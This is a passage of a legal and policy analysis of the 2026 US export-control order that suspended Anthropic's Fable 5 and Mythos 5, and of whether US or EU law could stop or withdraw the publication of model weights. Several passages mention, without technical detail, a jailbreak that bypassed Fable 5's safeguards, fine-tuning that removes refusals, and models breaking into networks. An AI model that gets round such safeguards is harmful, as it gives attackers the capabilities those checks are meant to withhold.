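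Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

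In export control law, a foreign person is, broadly, a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. So the order covered a German customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston and a German engineer at Anthropic's own office in San Francisco. An American in Berlin could in principle still use Fable 5 if the model itself stayed in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, and the order gave it no time to build one.

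Checking account holders' passports would not have identified every foreign user. Greenberg Traurig points out that many businesses had connected the models to their own software through the API, so a foreign employee or contractor might send requests to Fable 5 without knowing it. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the directive.

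### Two more letters

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June and talked to them almost daily. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). In Congress, Rep. Liccardo's office also questioned the order, which its letter of 18 June calls a significant new application of export control powers (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

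On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

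OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a small group of partners, at the government's request, although it had received no export order. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that the company said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how to release future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring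 back the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The day after the order, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* also reports him saying that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

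Kessler denied that a telephone call had caused the order and told Congress that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler cited CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, for that evaluation. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would explain why the two accounts differ.

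Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, so withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

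Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass itself added almost no risk.

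The case for the order is stronger if the government was worried about what someone might find next. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using the most dangerous ones. Anthropic conceded in its statement that someone will probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. After seeing a small failure days after launch, the government could reasonably want to know more before letting hundreds of millions of people keep using the model. But that argument applies to any powerful hosted model, and Jassy had raised the other companies' models with Bessent too.

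The choice of target made some observers suspicious because Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American laboratory's model whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

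William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let adversaries obtain military advantages, while strict ones push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption. European officials and other allies were already complaining to Semafor about how much they depended on decisions in Washington. An open-weight model is an obvious alternative for such buyers.

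### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The power was useful because the models had no entry of their own on the list of controlled items. The Biden administration had written a rule to add the weights of some models to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

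The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that BIS enforces. It covers any item subject to the regulations, and its application depends on who might obtain the item and what they might do with it. Suppose an American company sells a program abroad that normally needs no licence. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in China or Russia will obtain the program, it can inform the company that its sales now need a licence. Lawyers call the movement of an item to a forbidden user "diversion".

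Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the hacking abilities reported for these models gave a factual basis for fearing diversion. The law firm finds it harder to explain why the order applied to every foreign person in the world, when the provision is tied to a short list of countries. One possible explanation is that an intelligence service could open an account through a friendly company in a third country. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about links to China at one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. But a rule aimed at suspicious intermediaries would not need to cover ordinary office workers in Canada, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a rule this broad.

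### Whether access is an export

Both provisions apply only if export law covers AI models and letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Lawyers called the order novel because the government had not previously taken either position.

The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A missile's blueprint is technology, for example, because an engineer needs it to build the missile. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. Mayer Brown says that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996.

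The second position has more direct evidence against it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses software on a provider's computers has not received an export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. A Fable 5 user receives answers but not the weights, so by this reasoning Anthropic has exported nothing.

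Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches much the same conclusion about foreigners inside the United States. To cover them, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with Fable 5 as a release of the model.

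The government's best answer may be distillation, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using on its models. If access lets someone copy a model's abilities, there is some reason to treat access as a transfer. The Harvard essay responds that programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, which computers run, to source code, which people can read, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is not obvious why distillation should make access to a model one.

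Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead base its case on the models' answers. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could be controlled technology if the regulations cover that weapon, and Anthropic clearly delivers an answer to the person who asked for it. This theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

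In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. That is a sensible reading, though legislators also write bills to clear up doubts about powers an agency may already have. The objections to treating access as an export look stronger than the arguments for it, but Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

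If access is an export, any American company that offers AI over the internet may need to know its users' nationalities, and BIS could stop its foreign business with a letter. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with models that can produce working attacks. The firm suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that all developers would know whether their models meet them.

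### The lawsuit and the power that remains

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

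The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, ended without a decision on those questions. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, warned that any company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

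Kessler gave Congress much the same impression in July. When asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer had already questioned how voluntary the scheme was, given the export controls on Anthropic. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with the tests and a large amount of computing power. It is hard to know how much of this it would have offered anyway, since it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

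### Stopping a service

The June order shows how quickly a state can stop access to a hosted model. Fable 5 became unavailable less than five hours after the letter arrived, even though the legal basis was doubtful and the government had published no evidence. The shutdown could happen that fast because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Restoring access also depended on hosting. Anthropic added a classifier on its side, which applied to all Fable 5 users from 1 July.

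If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late for the copies people had already downloaded. The June order does not settle whether the government could have stopped publication beforehand. Weights are in one respect easier to restrict than access. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest example of technology in a model, and sending them abroad would involve an actual transfer. But export law excludes much information that is already public, and an order against publishing raises free-speech questions that an order to suspend a service may not.

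## Whether United States law could stop the publication of weights

Suppose an American company announces that it will post the weights of its new model on Hugging Face in a week. Outside testers have just used the model to break into a copy of a hospital group's network, and the hospitals need two months to fix the flaws the model found. Officials ask the company to wait, and it refuses. No federal statute expressly lets them forbid the upload. They would have to base an order on a law written for another purpose, then defend it in court against a free speech claim.

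### The published exclusion

The quickest tool is an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but naming the weights. The recipient's first defence would be the published exclusion. The current text of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR excludes unclassified technology or software from the export regulations once it "has been made available to the public" and people are free to pass it on. Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to make it available.

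The exclusion applies only to weights that have already been published. On Wednesday the weights are still on the company's servers, so a letter sent that day can cover them, but one sent on the Tuesday after the upload would be too late.

The company might argue that the exclusion also protects information on its way to publication, but the current rule fits that argument badly. *15 CFR Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2001) discussed technology that "has been or will be published", and the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* still includes information that will be published. The present section, which dates from 2016, is narrower and covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms submitted to journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that they become public if accepted. A company that uploads its own files is not waiting for anyone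 to accept them.

Even a completed upload might not qualify for the exclusion of open models if the licence limits what people can do with the files. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the exclusion as depending on a model's licence terms. If the company let anyone download the weights but forbade them to pass copies on, BIS could argue that its export controls still covered the weights.

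BIS could also add an exception for weights to the exclusion, which already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer. Those files stay controlled even after someone posts them. Another possibility, which Mayer Brown raises, is a temporary entry in category 0Y521, where BIS can put newly controlled items before it settles on a permanent classification.

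It is less clear whether posting a file counts as exporting it. If the company uploads the weights to a server in Virginia, nothing leaves the country until a foreigner downloads them. The export regulations treat putting certain encryption software on an open website as an export, but they have no equivalent provision for technology in general. The government would reply that the company knows foreigners will download the weights within minutes. It could also argue that the rule on military intelligence users, which it interpreted broadly in June to cover office workers in Canada, applies to a public download because Chinese intelligence officers can download the files too. No court has ruled on either argument.

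If the company ignored the letter and posted the weights, it would risk prosecution, with sentences of up to 20 years. Everyone else might still be free to copy the weights. Older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 CFR Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2011), describes a scientist whose grant requires the Energy Department to clear a paper before publication. Publishing without clearance could bring penalties under other laws, but it did not make the paper subject to the export rules. That example involves another agency's restriction, so a court might treat defiance of BIS's own letter differently.

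### The rule that spared open weights

BIS once wrote a control specifically for weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule, which dealt mainly with chips, also required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is roughly one addition or multiplication, and a chip that did a thousand trillion a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. According to WilmerHale, fine-tuning counted towards the total, but the rule did not necessarily cover the model's architecture and supporting code.

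The rule exempted any weights that qualified for the "published" exclusion. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's reason, which was that the benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

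In the hypothetical case, the government could point out that BIS had classified weights as technology, and that the word "currently" implies BIS thought it could require a licence for publication if the risks grew. The company could answer that BIS left publication alone the only time it considered the question in a formal rule, and that the next administration abandoned even the controls on closed weights. The government's argument helps to show that BIS has some power over weights, but not that BIS may use that power against a publisher.

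### Emergency powers and informational materials

The president could instead declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American sanctions. It allows the president to block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if the threat behind the emergency comes largely from abroad. Here the threat begins with an American company's model, though the government could argue that the danger comes from foreign hackers.

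A bigger obstacle is that the act does not let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this limit in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The listed examples include films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this limit.

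Weights are information in the everyday sense, and the company would compare them to the contents of a compact disc. The government would say that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas, and that a file used mainly to run a machine falls outside that purpose. It could also cite an exception for exports already controlled on national security grounds. That exception refers to an older export law that Congress has mostly repealed, so its present scope is uncertain.

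The limit also affects the is-informed letter, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, does not let BIS restrict items that the emergency powers act protects, apart from certain donations. If a court decided that weights were informational materials and that the exception did not apply, the letter would fail, and the court would not need to consider the First Amendment.

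### Secrecy orders and nuclear data

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret when publishing it would harm national security. These orders can cover privately funded work, but only if someone has applied to patent it. A company that had applied to patent a training method could receive an order covering that method, but it is unlikely to have sought a patent on the model's weights, which are a file of several trillion numbers.

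The Atomic Energy Act goes further, because it covers information that the government never handled. Data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. This doctrine is known as "born secret". The act also covers data about producing nuclear material and using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government would have a good argument that the weights contained restricted data if the company had trained its model on secret bomb designs, but it has no such argument about a model that breaks into hospitals' computers.

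Officials can't use the president's general classification order to classify a private developer's weights, because the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but think Congress would have to pass a new law to do it.

The government might also use the State Department's arms export rules to stop publication. Their definition of technical data depends on what the information can be used for, according to a Just Security article on the outputs of AI models. BIS says the Commerce Department's export regulations do not cover items that only the State Department controls. But the government would first have to connect the weights to a weapon or other item on the State Department's list, and a general model that also writes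 emails and checks tax returns fits that list poorly.

The government may have more success by asking, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed as a "de facto" licensing system, whose framework the administration had not published by October. This kind of pressure works on companies that want government contracts or fear a formal order, but the company in this example has already refused.

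### Newspapers and the hydrogen bomb

If the government finds a legal power to order a company not to publish weights, the company will argue that the order is a prior restraint, meaning one that forbids speech before it is published. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication, because a mistaken restraint keeps the public from ever hearing and judging the speech.

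The leading case is *New York Times v. United States*, from 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, had leaked a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government went to court to stop the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from printing more of it. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. In a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and lawyers now commonly use this phrase as the test. Some justices also considered it important that Congress had not authorised such an order.

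That decision still binds every American court. In the case of the hospitals, the government would have to show that attacks will almost certainly follow the release, and soon. It might show that some attacker would use the model, but it would find it harder to show that the damage was irreparable if a Chinese model that anyone could download was nearly as good.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won an order barring a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued the order under the Atomic Energy Act, reasoning that the article contained technical information that could help a country build the bomb, and that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

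The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information, and no higher court decided whether the judge had been right. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court. The case remains the best example of an American judge restraining technical information because of what readers might build with it, but it involved a thermonuclear weapon and a statute written for nuclear secrets, and the government could point to neither in the hospital case.

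### Source code and printable guns

The newspaper cases involved words that people read. In the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as arms, courts began to consider whether the same protection extends to software.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel's ruling covered source code, which programmers read and discuss, but not object code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules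 and they never decided it. The panel's ruling is therefore not binding even in California, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* is more useful as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it told judges to consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

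A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order against publishing code. Film studios had sued a hacker magazine for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but let the order stand because the law was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. *Bernstein* is much more favorable than *Corley* to the company in our example.

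The most recent appeals decision comes from the long dispute over Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. The State Department had used arms export rules to get the files taken offline, and settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts that New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and that the state made it a crime to distribute such files to people in New Jersey who were not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed now screens out those customers.

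In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the company's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). It held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had listed its file types without showing how people used them to express anything. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it had declined.

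Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* emphasises that the publisher has to show that its code is expressive, and that the possibility of expressive use isn't enough. Everytown campaigns for gun control, but its account matches the holding. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) sees some benefit for technology companies too, since the court confirmed that code can be protected speech if its owner presents the right facts.

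The ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something or requires further signs of expression. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices requested a response in September and the state filed its brief on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 26-184*, 2026). If the Court takes the case, its decision could settle much of the argument about weights.

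### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights. Engineers write training code in programming languages such as Python, and they read and learn from each other's work. The training process produces the weights, and an engineer could not convey an idea to a colleague by reading out a few billion parameters. On this view, weights are instructions to a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling or the gun files in New Jersey.

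The company's best reply is that researchers study weights to learn how models represent facts, why they produce deceptive answers or how they can be made safer, and publish what they find. A company that releases a model with a technical report can argue that the weights are evidence for the report, as a dataset is for a scientific paper. That would be an expressive use of the kind the Third Circuit found missing from Defense Distributed's complaint.

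The company could also argue that a language model, unlike a printed gun, mostly produces text. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before they could receive it. A ban on downloading a model would stop millions of people from using it to write and to find things out. The government could hardly defend such a ban by saying that a model is only a machine, since the same is true of a printing press.

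The comparison with a printing press works less well for a model that can act as well as produce text. When the hospital testers told the model to attack, it ran commands on other computers until it got in. The government can regulate that ability regardless of the opinions the model expresses.

*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the company's case by claiming that courts have consistently treated code as protected expression. The Third Circuit has now required proof of expressive use, and even the *Junger* court allowed regulation of what code does. But *Defense Distributed* does not settle the matter for weights, because the plaintiffs lost over what they failed to plead, and an AI company could easily plead more. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection, which seems the safer course for a government that wants its rules to survive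 in court.

A court would most likely find that releasing weights is partly speech, but still give the government considerable room to regulate what the model can do. An order that also blocked the technical report or the training code would be much harder to defend, because those are clearly meant for people to read.

### What test a narrow order would face

BIS could make its letter as modest as possible by restricting only the weights, setting the letter to expire after 60 days, citing the hospital test, and leaving the company free to publish its report and offer the model to Americans as a hosted service. If weights are not speech, a court would ask little more than whether BIS had the power to send the letter.

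If weights are partly speech, the legal test depends on whether the order is aimed at their content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a rule that applies because of the ideas someone expresses, so the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Other rules that restrict speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably closely. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but accepted that Congress was worried about Chinese access to Americans' data rather than about the app's videos.

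The hospital order looks more like the second kind of rule. BIS objects to break-ins, and would do so even if the model never produced a sentence of English. A letter based on a biological incident would be more open to a free-speech challenge, since the model's dangerous ability might be explaining something to a reader. Mark and Scher expect bioweapon instructions to count as speech, so a ban on weights that contain them could face strict scrutiny, a harder legal test, even though the possible harm is greater.

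Mark and Scher think such an order could still survive. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court in 2010 let the government forbid a charity from training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Open weights could likewise give dangerous people resources they lack. But the charity planned to work directly with named groups, and the Court distinguished this from independent speech to the public. A company that posts weights for everyone is closer to an independent speaker, so *Holder* helps the government less than Mark and Scher suggest.

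The company would try to avoid both levels of scrutiny by calling the letter a prior restraint and asking the court to apply the *New York Times* test. The form of the order matters to this argument. Mark and Scher distinguish a flat ban on publication from a licensing scheme, which courts can accept if it sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, provides access to a judge and makes the government justify a refusal. A scheme that doesn't depend on the content of speech doesn't need all of these safeguards.

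An is-informed letter comes with few procedural safeguards. BIS has published no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release, and its rules allow up to 90 days for a decision on a licence application, longer than the hospital order would last. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. BIS could improve its chances in court by promising a decision within days and sending the company its evidence in writing. Anthropic says it did not get written evidence in June.

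With those changes, a short order based on a documented incident has a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. The two months would give the hospitals time to fix known flaws, and the company would lose little it could not recover. The company's best evidence against the order would be a test showing that models already available for download could carry out the same attack, as Anthropic found when it checked the bypass that led to the June order. If the government asked for another 60 days after the hospitals had fixed the flaws, its case would be much weaker.

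### Where export controls can still work

All of this concerns an American company that announces its plans. US law can do little about a company in Beijing that posts weights from a Chinese server, or about an American company that posts them without warning. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after publication, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

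The exclusion for published information removes control over the information, but not over the hardware needed to use it. A foreign group that downloads a model the size of Kimi K3 still needs dozens of advanced chips to run it, and BIS can refuse a licence for those chips even if the weights are public. BIS can also control what the company has kept private, such as unreleased versions of the model or technical knowledge that its engineers would pass on to a foreign customer.

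Control over chips works best against large users. It won't stop someone who rents American hardware through a cloud company, since BIS has said in published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. It also won't stop an attacker who needs only a small model. Cheaper hardware and more efficient models will weaken it further. If the government fears that a criminal gang will attack hospitals next month, it has to act before the weights are uploaded.

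### The best reading of the law

The government could probably delay the release but probably could not ban it indefinitely. BIS would have to send its letter before the upload, because the letter could not control weights already published without restrictions. It would have to base the letter on evidence of what this model can do that others can't, exempt the company's papers and code, set an early end date and give the company a quick way to challenge the letter. The nuclear and patent laws would rarely help the government, and the emergency powers act might well protect the company.

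The weakest step in this reading is the claim that a power over exports lets BIS stop an American from publishing something in the United States. Congress gave BIS authority over items that leave the country or reach foreign persons. The government would be using that authority to keep weights from Americans as well, because a public download is open to both. It would have to persuade a court that posting is an export and that weights are not protected informational materials, and it would then still face a First Amendment challenge. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also wary of agencies that claim large new powers under old statutes, and Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme would therefore need new legislation. A single 60-day letter is a smaller step, and a judge who had seen the hospital evidence might let it stand during the case, which could outlast the 60 days.

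## Powers to block or withdraw a model in the European Union and in proposed laws

The AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, was written for AI models and explicitly mentions withdrawal and recall, whereas American officials would have to stretch an export law to delay the hospital model. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Unlike China, the EU does not require developers to get a licence before they release a model's weights, so the Commission has to notice a release and react to it.

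### Relief for open models

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Lawmakers reasoned that an open release is already fairly transparent but may reveal little about the training data, so they kept the other two requirements.

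To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and can't charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out research-only licences and those that make companies ask permission once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence had such a clause, at 700 million monthly users. A developer may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

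### The computing threshold

The relief ends if a model presents systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule on exporting weights. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if the model has equivalent abilities or impact.

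Kimi K3 has almost certainly passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025.

Recital 104, in the Act's preamble, says that a model with systemic risk is not excused from the Act's obligations merely because it is transparent and has an open licence.

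Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission could hear about an open model months before anyone can download it.

A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Moonshot, for example, could point out that its best model was about three months behind closed models. But the provider has to prove its case, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

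Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards will usually have none of these duties. The Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it used more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so in practice only the original developer has to plan for the removal of safeguards.

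### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, it can demand documents and then, under *Article 92*, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access the company's own staff have. The Office can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

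The Commission can then ask the provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

The Act's text sets a lower standard of proof for withdrawing or recalling a model than for reducing a risk. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but a request for withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. A judge would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure, because EU law requires regulators to act proportionately.

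The July 2026 regulation adds a faster route. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding). This is the closest EU law comes to an order against publishing weights. The Commission could use this power well against a company that knew its model could break into hospitals' computer systems and did nothing, since the Act requires providers to reduce such risks. It would be harder to use against a company that had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

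A company could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power. The Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines don't mention interim bans, and they authorise the Commission to write detailed rules only for evaluations and fines. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures.

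### Weights that people already have

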